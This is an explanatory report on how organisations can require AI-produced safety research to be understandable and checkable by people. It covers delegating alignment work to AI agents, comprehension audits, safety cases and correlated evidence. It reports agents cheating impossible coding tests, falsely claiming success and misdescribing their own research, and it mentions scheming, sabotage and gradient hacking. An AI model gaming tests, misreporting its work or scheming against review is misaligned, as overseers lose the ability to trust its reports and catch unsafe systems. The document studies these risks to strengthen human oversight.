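# Legibility requirements for AI-produced safety research

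## Delegating safety research to AI and the demand that people understand it

A legibility requirement is a rule under which an organisation accepts research by AI systems only in a form that people can check and learn from. Such rules matter a great deal for AI safety research because developers use its results to help decide which systems to build and release next. *Delegated safety research* is safety research that people assign to *AI research agents*, which are AI systems that plan, run and write up research with little human direction. Much of it is alignment research, the study of how to make an AI system do what the people in charge of it intend.

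### The plan and how far it has come

In 2022, before AI agents could do alignment research, Jan Leike proposed that researchers aim first for a "minimum viable product", an AI good enough at alignment research to help align its successors. Leike went on to co-lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, developed the case for delegation in an April 2025 essay. Carlsmith's goal is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building that should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researchers, so trying this first rules out no options. It may also be possible even if aligning a superintelligence directly is beyond human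 researchers. Speed is another reason to delegate, because if AI labour accelerates the development of more capable systems while safety work waits for a small number of human researchers, the safety work will probably arrive too late.

OpenAI made delegating safety research to AI its stated goal in 2023, when its Superalignment team announced that it would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike still considers this a much easier problem than aligning systems smarter than people. The agent would have to do the work as well as human researchers, and people would have to trust it more than themselves to do so.

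*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how such a programme would run. Many copies of the current agent work with human researchers to study how to align the next agent. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the next agent is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps assess the one after it. People do a smaller fraction of the work in each round. If an assessment wrongly finds an agent safe, the developer releases an unsafe system and also puts it to work on the next assessment.

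In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on the share of research and development that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power, starting with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or collaborates with people under their close direction, but it does not yet work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

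OpenAI uses a different measure, and reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company believes it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also serve as a safety or alignment researcher. For now, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic after spending 11 weeks investigating the company's internal research. In November it concluded that most of AI's contribution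 still came from its use as an assistant, with signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

These figures describe AI research as a whole, most of which aims at more capable systems. The closest thing to a safety figure comes from Anthropic. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, as did about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research and development. The evidence about what AI does in safety research is more scattered. Current models can write the code for an alignment experiment, run it and plot the results under some supervision, Transformer notes, and companies already use them to interpret how other models work internally and to search new models for bad behaviour. In April 2026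 Anthropic published the first open-ended safety project that its agents had run from end to end.

### When approval stops affecting safety

A person still signs off on the research, but the approval may not be a real check. Suppose agents complete 10,000 research tasks every day, each of which would take a person four hours. That is 5,000 human workdays of research each day. The researcher in charge still has to approve the work before anything goes ahead, but has read almost none of it and would not know if the agents had invented their safety results. The approval has become a formality, and because the change was gradual, no record shows when it happened.

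Alignment researchers describe a developer in this position as having "passed the buck" to AI. A definition from 2025 sets two conditions: AI agents perform most of the company's internal AI software research and development, and human oversight of those agents has little bearing on how safe the situation is. Formal authority does not enter into it. A company can keep every approval step on its organisation chart and still meet both conditions. From then on its safety rests on something other than people noticing that a result looks wrong, and the developer needs to know what that something is. (The conditions under which passing the buck would be a safe choice are a further question, which comes up under the costs of legibility requirements.)

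The laboratories' figures provide evidence about the first condition but hardly any about the second. On Anthropic's scale, Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that this definition does not require the person to understand anything. They consider OpenAI's count of human interventions the closest to a measure of understanding, but it does not distinguish between a researcher who intervenes after reading the code and one who intervenes merely because the output looked wrong.

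Some staff describe experiencing the second condition. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and nobody has published a survey of how common the experience is. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company can then wait for the reviewers or go ahead without them, and competition favours going ahead.

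### Correct, checkable, understood

A mathematician who accepts a theorem because a reliable program has verified every step of its proof has an excellent reason to accept it, even if she can't follow the proof. Bodkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is meaningless. The mathematician does still lack something, and identifying it requires separating three things that a legibility requirement might secure.

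AI-produced safety research is *correct* if its conclusions are true or its stated uncertainty is about right. It is *checkable* if a checker with limited time and ability will accept it when it is correct and reject it when it is not, whether or not the checker understands it. People *understand* it if they can, without help from AI, explain a result, predict what changes if its conditions change, find its errors and build on it.

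Each can occur without the other two. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent about a lie detector, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags dishonest answers.

- The agent reports that the detector will fail in long conversations, and gives no data or reasons. It happens to be right. Nobody can tell this report from a false one, and nobody knows why the detector fails.
- The agent reports that the detector catches 95% of lies and attaches the test questions and a script. A technician who has no idea how the detector works runs the script and gets 71%. The work was wrong, and the check exposed it.
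- The agent argues from theory that the detector will also work on next year's model. The research team can explain each step, extend the argument to other detectors and name the assumption on which it would collapse. That assumption is false, but no one can test it until next year's model exists.

The distinction matters in practice because a rule that secures one of these can appear to secure all three. If the only aim is to avoid acting on false results, checkability may be enough. But a checker tests only what someone has set it to test, and deciding what to test, or noticing that an old result no longer applies to a new system, takes understanding.

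### How agents without hidden aims can mislead

Much worry about delegation concerns *scheming*, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective, for example by sabotaging the research. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, which would lead developers to deploy a dangerous system in good faith.

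The argument depends on what kind of task safety research is, and it follows Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Success on a *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, is verifiable, and experts reliably agree about it. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few people could define exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. On a *hard-to-supervise* task, there is no clear test of success and human judgement is also systematically flawed. A laboratory could hire more reviewers to cancel out random errors, but if the reviewers all err in the same direction, hiring more of them increases confidence in the judgement without correcting it.

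Safety research contains many such tasks because researchers cannot directly test what they want to know. A team building a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark and try again, but a team studying whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance cannot give it that chance. The team instead studies stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, weaker models with deliberately planted flaws, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the stand-ins imply about the powerful model and combine many such judgements, whose uncertainties are correlated, into one assessment. Early in automation, people make most of these judgements while agents run the experiments. Later, the agents propose the measures, choose the directions and draft the assessments, and the human researchers come to resemble a funding body that reads reports from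 its grant holders.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that human science has the same weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. The delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment, people may discover that an assessment was over-optimistic only by deploying the dangerous system.

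So the case for special rules on AI work depends on whether errors in it are harder to spot than errors in human work. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that they are.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. This optimisation pressure can make review a worse guide to the quality of the work, even as the work improves. Suppose a hypothetical agent makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. They catch 50 errors in all and miss 50. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 50 errors that remain, reviewers catch only 9. Judging by the errors they find, the agent has become more than five times as reliable, but the number they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41.

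Agents do not reason as people do, so they may make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that reviewers do not look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. That mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it, but models can also pick up subtler clues about who wrote a text, through channels that a human reviewer would not think to check.

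Agents that share weights, training data and training methods tend to share blind spots, which makes their research more correlated. Ten papers from ten copies of one model may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent papers.

Agents produce more research than people do, and the more results an assessment draws on, the more hidden connections there can be between them. More output also means more errors, even if the error rate stays the same, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more of them.

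The safety solution for a very capable system might depend on concepts foreign to human thought, or on rules of thumb that a model has learned from more data than any person could read. If reviewers can't follow the argument for that solution, they won't be able to find errors in it.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. It is well established that agents produce misleading work. On coding tasks that evaluators had made impossible, Claude Opus 4.7, an April 2026 model, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But these false reports were easy to identify because the evaluators knew the tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors of current models are relatively easy to catch. The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is a forecast based on how developers train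 these systems, and nobody has yet measured it on safety research. The last of the five reasons is the most speculative, while the argument from volume doesn't depend on any assumption about future systems.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of alignment research, seeing it as ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. In this view, agents could do a great deal of it before anyone has to trust them with conceptual questions, which people can check only by thinking hard. Bowkis and colleagues disagree partly because they think even a clean experiment ends in a fuzzy judgement about what it implies for a more capable model. Carlsmith does grant a disadvantage that the list of five leaves out. People usually have some evidence, apart from the paper itself, that a human colleague was trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get for an agent,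 so they have to rely more on the work and the form it comes in.

### Four forms of requirement

A laboratory, funder or regulator that wants delegated safety research to be legible can ask for four things. The first is written arguments and summaries, in which the agent states its claims, assumptions and evidence for a reader to examine. This is the most flexible form and the only one that can convey a fuzzy judgement in full, but it is the most exposed to optimisation pressure, because readers can mistake a persuasive text for a sound one.

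A developer can ask the AI for proofs in a formal language, so that a program can verify every step. Such proofs are the easiest kind of research to check, but people may not understand them at all. They also work best for precisely defined questions, and someone still has to judge whether the theorem applies to the system the developer plans to deploy.

Other people can check an experiment's reported numbers by rerunning it, as with the lie detector that caught 71% of lies rather than 95%. But a rerun does not show whether the experiment measured the right thing. If the test questions were unlike any real lie, a second laboratory would get the same figure without learning how well the detector catches real lies.

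The remaining form of the requirement applies to people. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent examiners question the team responsible for a piece of research, much as in a thesis defence, and the team must answer without AI assistance. If the team fails, development of that work stops until the team has repaired the gap in its understanding. The examiners grade only understanding. Under the proposed rubric, a team does not fail for an error of scientific judgement, so it could pass while being wrong about its result.

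## Deciding what must be understood, by whom and how well

Nobody can understand every detail of 10,000 research tasks a day, so whoever writes a legibility requirement must first decide who needs to understand which parts of the work, and how well.

In an invented case, an AI research agent reports that a new model stays honest under pressure. The agent put the model in 1,000 situations that gave it a reason to lie, such as selling a car with a fault the buyer had not noticed, and reports a lie rate of 3%. It concludes that the company can let the model work without supervision on long tasks for customers.

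### A scale of understanding

People can grasp this report to very different degrees. From weakest to strongest:

- *Knowing the claim.* A manager can repeat that the lie rate was 3%, but could not answer a question about it.
- *Following the argument.* A reader can explain why the agent asked each question twice, first without pressure to find out what the model believes and then with pressure, and how the answers produce the 3%.
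- *Predicting what happens when conditions change.* She can say, before anyone runs the test, whether the rate would probably rise if the model had its own mistake to hide instead of a car's fault, and why.
- *Finding errors.* She notices that the 3% leaves out 200 conversations that the grading program could not classify.
- *Reconstructing or extending the work.* Given only the question and no help from AI, she could design a sound test herself, or adapt this one to tasks that last for hours.

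The order is only approximate, because a good statistician may spot the missing conversations without any idea how the model would behave in a new situation. So it is safer to name the ability each part of the work requires than to give each reader a single grade.

Asking readers whether they have understood cannot replace testing these abilities. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) also describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are quite wrong.

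De Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on the feeling. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) applies this criterion to an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts every experiment. The oracle would transform science, but scientists who could only consult it would not understand the phenomena it predicted. A safety team is in a similar position if it has to rerun the agent's script to learn how any change would affect the lie rate. Whether a theory is intelligible also depends on the reader's training.

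Catherine Elgin, another philosopher, also ties understanding to what people can do with it, such as applying it to new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that a person must grasp the right explanation, not merely have it. Alison Hills points out that people can accept an explanation on someone's word with only a vague sense of how the reason bears on the conclusion. "What if" questions can reveal whether someone has grasped an explanation, and *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) bases a test of understanding on them. Experts will not always answer such questions well. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited counterfactual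 reasoning among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

Some philosophers deny that any of this sets understanding apart from ordinary knowledge, which also involves abilities. A requirement can leave that dispute open, because the abilities are what matter for safety under either view. It matters more in practice whether understanding must be accurate. *Explicating objectual understanding* treats understanding as a matter of degree, with dimensions that include how well a theory fits the facts, the ability to use the theory and the justification for accepting it. A legibility requirement should still treat correctness separately, since examiners can test understanding long before anyone knows whether a result is true.

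### The level below which oversight is empty

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the minimum understanding of a task that people must retain to oversee an AI's work on it. People below the threshold can still approve the work without being able to govern it.

Lin and colleagues divide the threshold into three capacities. *Verification* is the ability to prove an output wrong, for instance by spotting an unsupported step in fluent writing. *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning, with its assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an automated summary. *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise that evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. This standard is close to the top of the scale, and a reviewer who can only follow an agent's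 argument does not meet it.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once people's understanding drops below a threshold. Normally the AI fills the gaps in what people know, the tests pass and nobody notices the loss. When something goes wrong, someone has to work out which assumption failed, and by then they are out of practice. A more reliable AI doesn't remove the danger, because rarer failures give people fewer chances to learn. The mechanism is plausible, but Lin and colleagues argue for the sudden collapse without measuring it, and in their research agenda they still call for studies of which abilities people lose under which kinds of automation. If understanding fades gradually, there is no natural minimum to discover, and an organisation has to choose how much risk it will accept.

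To apply the idea, an organisation specifies what people must continue to understand, how it will check this without AI help, and what would count as failure. Software engineers, for example, should understand a program's assumptions and the ways it can fail. The organisation can test this by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. If they can only hand the bug back to the AI, they are below the threshold, and the organisation should redesign the workflow, change the human role or move the responsibility to people who can carry it. Lin and colleagues add that nobody should bear responsibility for work they have no way to check.

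Lin and colleagues leave much of their threshold for others to specify. They work through examples from software, healthcare and education, but not AI research. They recommend periodic checks but set no pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues also do not specify how to apply the principle to frontier AI developers, or provide an audit with binding consequences. It is also unclear how much of the reasoning people must be able to reconstruct. Lin and colleagues write that the threshold does not require "full reasoning reconstruction", but then ask people to be able to rebuild the reasoning chain. They don't expect programmers to memorise syntax, so they probably mean the main structure of the reasoning and not every step. They define the threshold for one person in one role, and leave to future research how a team could meet it together.

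### Which research can rest on tests

The right level of understanding depends partly on the kind of research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes three kinds. *Empirical alignment research* means designing and running experiments, given some notion of what to aim for. *Conceptual alignment research* means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. *Direct alignment work* makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part.

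Cotton-Barratt made these distinctions to help decide what to automate, but they also help decide where people need deep understanding. For each kind of work, whoever writes a requirement can ask whether a test would expose a bad result even if nobody understood it.

In empirical research, people can often see that a method improves results without understanding why it works. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them. On all ten hidden benchmarks, models trained with the agents' top-ranked method scored better than the untrained model.

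People had to choose the benchmarks, and the results depended heavily on that choice. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A hidden benchmark also offers no protection against a flaw it shares with the visible ones. If all of them count an evasive answer as honest, a method that teaches the model to evade will pass every test. So empirical work can rely on tests only if someone understands the measures deeply. Studying the measures is also an efficient use of human attention, because Chen and colleagues selected their best methods from roughly 150 candidates, and a person could judge all of them by the same handful of benchmarks.

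Conceptual research has no equivalent safeguard because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. If an agent wrongly argues that honesty in short conversations is good evidence of honesty in general, no script will catch the mistake. The people who accept such work should therefore be able to find errors in it and rebuild its main argument, though even that may not be enough on hard-to-supervise tasks.

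Direct alignment work falls in between. A company can test the finished system, but Cotton-Barratt warns that developers may be better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. Optimising the best available metric could then produce a worse system than following the process that researchers think most likely to work. A technique that succeeds on one generation of models might also fail on the next. The people responsible for a change in training therefore need to be able to predict its effects beyond the test. For routine work, such as removing duplicate documents from the training data, a simple check is enough.

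### Who has to understand

Requiring one person to understand everything makes it clear whom to question, and it works for a small experiment. But one project can now involve hundreds of agent runs, and Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one person to answer for all of it. They would let a team answer collectively, provided that at least one member can answer for each important aspect. In their audits, the team must understand some aspects in more depth than others.

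A team can meet this standard without anyone understanding how the parts of the work fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on many philosophical accounts, understanding something involves grasping how its parts depend on one another. Suppose an engineer knows that the grading program skips any answer it cannot classify, and a researcher knows that the model tends to answer vaguely when it is hiding something. Each can explain her own part, but unless they share what they know, neither will realise that the skipped answers may be the most dishonest ones. At least one person should therefore understand how the parts fit together, even if she relies on colleagues for the details.

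Outside reviewers have less stake in the result and may not share the team's assumptions, but "external review" is too vague a requirement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) stresses that overseers' knowledge, skills and motivation have to fit the task. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives an example from medicine, where one person might monitor a system's overall technical performance while doctors evaluate individual outputs. Safety research can divide the work in a similar way, with one reviewer checking the statistics and another checking the measure. Review cannot replace the team's own understanding, because if the company changes how it uses the model after the reviewers have left, the team has to notice that the old result may no longer apply.

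Executives and regulators who decide on a release will mostly rely on experts. Knowledge passes easily from one person to another. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can too, and those who think it can generally require that the listener already has the right concepts. If an expert tells an executive that the honesty test did not cover long tasks, the executive knows this but may not see that the same gap affects another product next month.

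An executive can rely on an expert when the expert has examined the question the decision depends on and the executive can consult her again if circumstances change. The executive also needs a reason to trust her besides her confidence, such as a record of finding errors in similar work. If experts disagree, the executive has to understand why, because choosing the more persuasive expert doesn't test whether she is right.

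Someone in the chain must also have the understanding that everyone else relies on. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" (an OpenAI model) to read the first one's outputs. An expert who works this way may pass an AI's summary to an executive who believes a person has understood the work.

### Assigning readers to the honesty claim

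The agent's claim that the new model stays honest under pressure has five parts, and each could be wrong in its own way.

| Part | Possible flaw | Reader | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure: a lie is an answer under pressure that contradicts the model's answer without pressure | A model that misleads by evading the question counts as honest | Lead researcher and an outside reviewer | Reconstruct or extend |
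| Data: 1,000 situations | Most involve selling something, and none gives the model a mistake of its own to hide | Lead researcher, with someone who knows the customers' tasks | Predict what other situations would change |
| Code: a program that runs and grades the conversations | It skips 200 answers that it cannot classify | Engineer | Follow the grading rules, and test the rest |
| Analysis: 24 lies in 800 graded conversations | The 3% ignores the skipped conversations | Statistician | Find errors |
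| Inference to deployment: the model is safe to use on long tasks unsupervised | The test conversations last minutes and the tasks last hours | Lead researcher and an outside reviewer | Find errors |
| | | Executive who approves the release | Predict what would reverse the decision |

The measure needs the deepest understanding because every later number depends on it, and a rerun would not expose a flaw in it.

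The engineer can check most of the code by testing it. She can feed the program 50 conversations in which she already knows whether the model lied, and compare its grades with her own. But she might not think to include an answer that the program cannot classify, so she should also read the rule for skipping conversations. The statistician can then work out how much that rule matters. The model could have lied in all 200 skipped conversations, in which case the true rate would be 224 lies in 1,000, or 22.4%, more than seven times the reported rate. She can calculate this without a theory of how the model works.

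The executive needs to be able to say, without asking an AI, what would make her withdraw her approval, such as evidence that the model hides its mistakes during long tasks. She does not need to follow the code or the statistics. But if she can only suggest asking the agent again, someone else should make the decision, because she is in the same position as the engineer who hands the bug back to the AI.

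## Requiring written arguments and summaries that people can check

The honesty claim was easy to divide among readers because it had only five parts. A written argument that a new model is safe to release might rest on hundreds of experiments, most of which no person will ever read. The written work therefore has to be clear and also allow someone who reads a small part of the research to draw a justified conclusion about the rest.

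### Arguments that people can check in pieces

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A 2025 plan for handing responsibility to AI would have agents write safety cases that are *locally verifiable*, which means that a reader can check each claim by itself against a document stating its assumptions and evidence. An assumption that needs defending gets its own such document, so the case forms a tree with the main conclusion at the top.

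The evidence also has to be divisible into parts that a reader can check separately. She can check training data one task at a time if each task makes sense alone, and a long program one function at a time if she can assume that the other functions do what their descriptions say.

Take the invented report on the model that lied in 3% of test conversations. Its top document would conclude that the company can let the model work unsupervised on long tasks, and would list three assumptions:

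- The model lied in about 3% of the test conversations.
- It lies no more often in tasks that last for hours than in conversations that last for minutes.
- Misleading answers that the test does not count as lies will not harm customers.

Each of these would have its own supporting document. The one about the 3% would depend on the grading program working, and another document would describe that program and include its code.

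The reader starts at the top and checks only whether the conclusion would follow if all three assumptions were true. She then opens the document for one assumption and checks its argument the same way. She also questions the agent as she goes. If she asks whether it considered that the model might evade questions instead of lying, the agent directs her to the passage in its logs where it did, and she reads it. After many such checks, she may become confident that the agents did roughly what a good human team would have done in several years, and that more work of her own would change little.

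Writing the assumptions down is useful even before anyone samples them. The assumption about misleading answers looks doubtful as soon as someone states it, but a fluent report could rely on it without mentioning it. If a later experiment refutes an assumption, the team can look up every claim that depended on it.

The questions are a weaker check than they seem, because a reader can only ask about objections that occur to her, and the agent chooses the passage she sees. The agent may also have considered an objection but answered it badly. So she should sometimes search the logs for evidence against the agent's answer, either herself or with a differently trained model.

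It is also uncertain how much safety research can take this form. The plan is optimistic because the existing literature on AI safety seems fairly easy to check in pieces. But some pieces stay difficult however small they are. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Dividing up the argument still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how far that holds in alignment research. (Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check, which changes the model as well as the format of its work.)

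### What a random sample can find

Suppose a safety case has 200 steps, and an error in one of them invalidates the conclusion. A reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of picking the bad one. If she recognises the error only half the time when she sees it, her chance of finding it falls to 5%. To have a 90% chance, she would need to check 180 steps and be certain to recognise the error if she saw it.

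Sampling is much better at detecting widespread carelessness. If 10 of the 200 steps are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that the work is not full of errors, but very weak evidence against a single fatal one. A reader who initially thought it 50% likely that the case contained one fatal error should still think it 47% likely after finding nothing wrong in 20 steps.

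She can do better by choosing which steps to read. Suppose the conclusion depends on only 40 of the steps, and she knows which they are. Checking 20 of those gives her a 50% chance of finding the error. But someone has to identify the 40, and if the agent does it, she is relying on the agent to correctly identify the weak points in its own argument.

Other models can help by flagging suspicious steps. The developer can also measure how well the whole procedure works by planting errors in copies of the safety case. If readers find only 4 of 20 planted errors, a clean review of the real case is not very reassuring. Finding 19 would make a clean review more reassuring, but the test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

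### Why sound pieces can make an unsound whole

A reader who checked all 200 steps could still miss an error that lies in no single step.

A word's meaning may change from one document to another. For example, one document might show that a model rarely lies, where "lying" means contradicting an answer it gave without pressure. Another might argue that a model that rarely lies needs no supervision, where "lying" means misleading anyone in any way. Both could be correct, but together they do not show that this model needs no supervision, because it might mislead people without contradicting itself.

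Small doubts about individual steps also add up. If the conclusion depends on all 200 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 13%. A reader could reasonably accept each step as almost certainly true and still approve an argument that probably contains an error.

A safety case can also leave out necessary work. If the agent never tested the model on long tasks and nobody listed that as an assumption, a reader checking the case will find no false statement. To notice the omission, the reader has to know what the case should include, which takes more understanding than checking what is there.

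Bowkis and colleagues worry most about correlated evidence. They imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Their example is the persona selection model, which holds that training largely selects and refines one of the characters a model has learned to play. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers may be unsound.

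An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A reviewer initially assigns a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the agent is scheming. Each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them divide the odds by 1,024, leaving 1 to 9,216, or a chance of about 0.01%.

Now suppose that after reading all ten papers, the reviewer still sees a 20% chance that their shared assumption is false, and that if it is false the papers show nothing. In that case she is back where she started, at 10%. Her overall estimate combines the two possibilities:

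0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2%

This is almost 200 times the estimate for independent papers, although she has not found a mistake in any of them. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of papers.

| Number of papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share an assumption with a 20% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
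| 5 | 0.35% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

After the first few papers, more papers hardly lower the estimate, and no number of them can bring it below 2%. An experiment that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 20% to 5% would lower the estimate to about 0.5%. The reviewer should therefore ask the agents to test the assumption before they write an eleventh paper that relies on it.

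She can do this only if she knows about the assumption. A shared technique for studying a model's internal activity is easy to see, but a bias that all the agents acquired from the same training, or one that all the human reviewers share, is harder to see. Comparing papers two at a time would also miss some dependencies entirely. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

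Dependencies can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of *gradient hacking*, in which a model manipulates its own training. If the next agent learns to do this, every paper that assumed it could not will fail at once.

Legibility requirements can include a list of the assumptions that several pieces of evidence share, with the overall estimate recalculated as if each one were false in turn. Bowkis and colleagues also mention that Bayesian belief networks, a safety engineering method for diagramming how uncertain claims depend on one another, might help. Such a diagram shows only those links that somebody thought of, but it is still better than a single number because a critic can point out a missing dependency.

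### Compressing a body of research

To give people less evidence to read, a developer could base its overall safety assessment on a small set of papers chosen by an agent, such as the ten most important out of a thousand. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this avoids the difficulty of combining many papers but requires trusting the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

They suggest an alternative they call *compactification*. From time to time, an agent would write a few research outputs from scratch to capture the findings of the whole body of research. A separate agent would then read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would give the compressed version a higher score, and developers could train agents to improve that score. People could keep up with the research by reading these outputs, and would have far fewer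 documents to check and combine.

The score is attractive because nobody has to judge a summary's quality by eye. Suppose one of the thousand papers found that a method for making models honest stops working under time pressure. If the summary leaves this out, the predicting agent will probably get that paper's conclusion wrong, and the score will fall.

Bowkis and colleagues list the proposal among ideas for future research and report no trial of it. It would need a way to handle omissions that barely affect the score. Suppose 97 papers conclude that a monitoring system works and three conclude that it fails. A summary that says only that the system works would let the predicting agent get 97% of the conclusions right, but it would leave out the three results that matter most for safety. Developers could give more weight to alarming results, but someone would first have to decide which results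 are alarming.

Details that do not change a paper's conclusion may also be left out. The predicting agent could correctly guess that the honesty test found a lie rate of 3% without learning that the grading program skipped 200 conversations. The score measures agreement with the original papers, so it cannot detect an error common to all of them, such as counting evasive answers as honest. Turning ten papers into one does not remove the 20% chance that they share a false assumption, either.

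Another problem is that the score measures how well the summary informs another AI, but the summary has to inform people. An agent with similar training might fill in gaps that would confuse a person. Human reviewers could do the prediction task for some of the papers. They would read the compressed version, write down what they expect a randomly chosen paper's conclusions and main weaknesses to be, and then open the paper. This would use up some of the time that compression saves, but it would catch omissions that the automatic score misses.

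### Whether agents' reports match their work

A summary can be no more reliable than the paper it summarizes, and AI agents often misreport their own research. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems and wrote a paper on each. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed every integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 4, while six of the nine agents had none.

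These exact figures call for some caution. The business news outlet Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and that human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. An agent may also be more likely to overstate its progress on an unsolved problem than on routine work.

*Beyond the Text* (2026) found a lower rate of misreporting in a different set of agent-written research. Of 96 projects, 28 had at least one mismatch between the claims and the code. The most common problem was that the agent had not implemented the method it described. Another was that information about the correct answers had leaked into the training data, which makes results look better than they are. In 33 projects, rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers, but eight of those projects also had a mismatch, so a project can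 report reproducible numbers and still misdescribe how it produced them.

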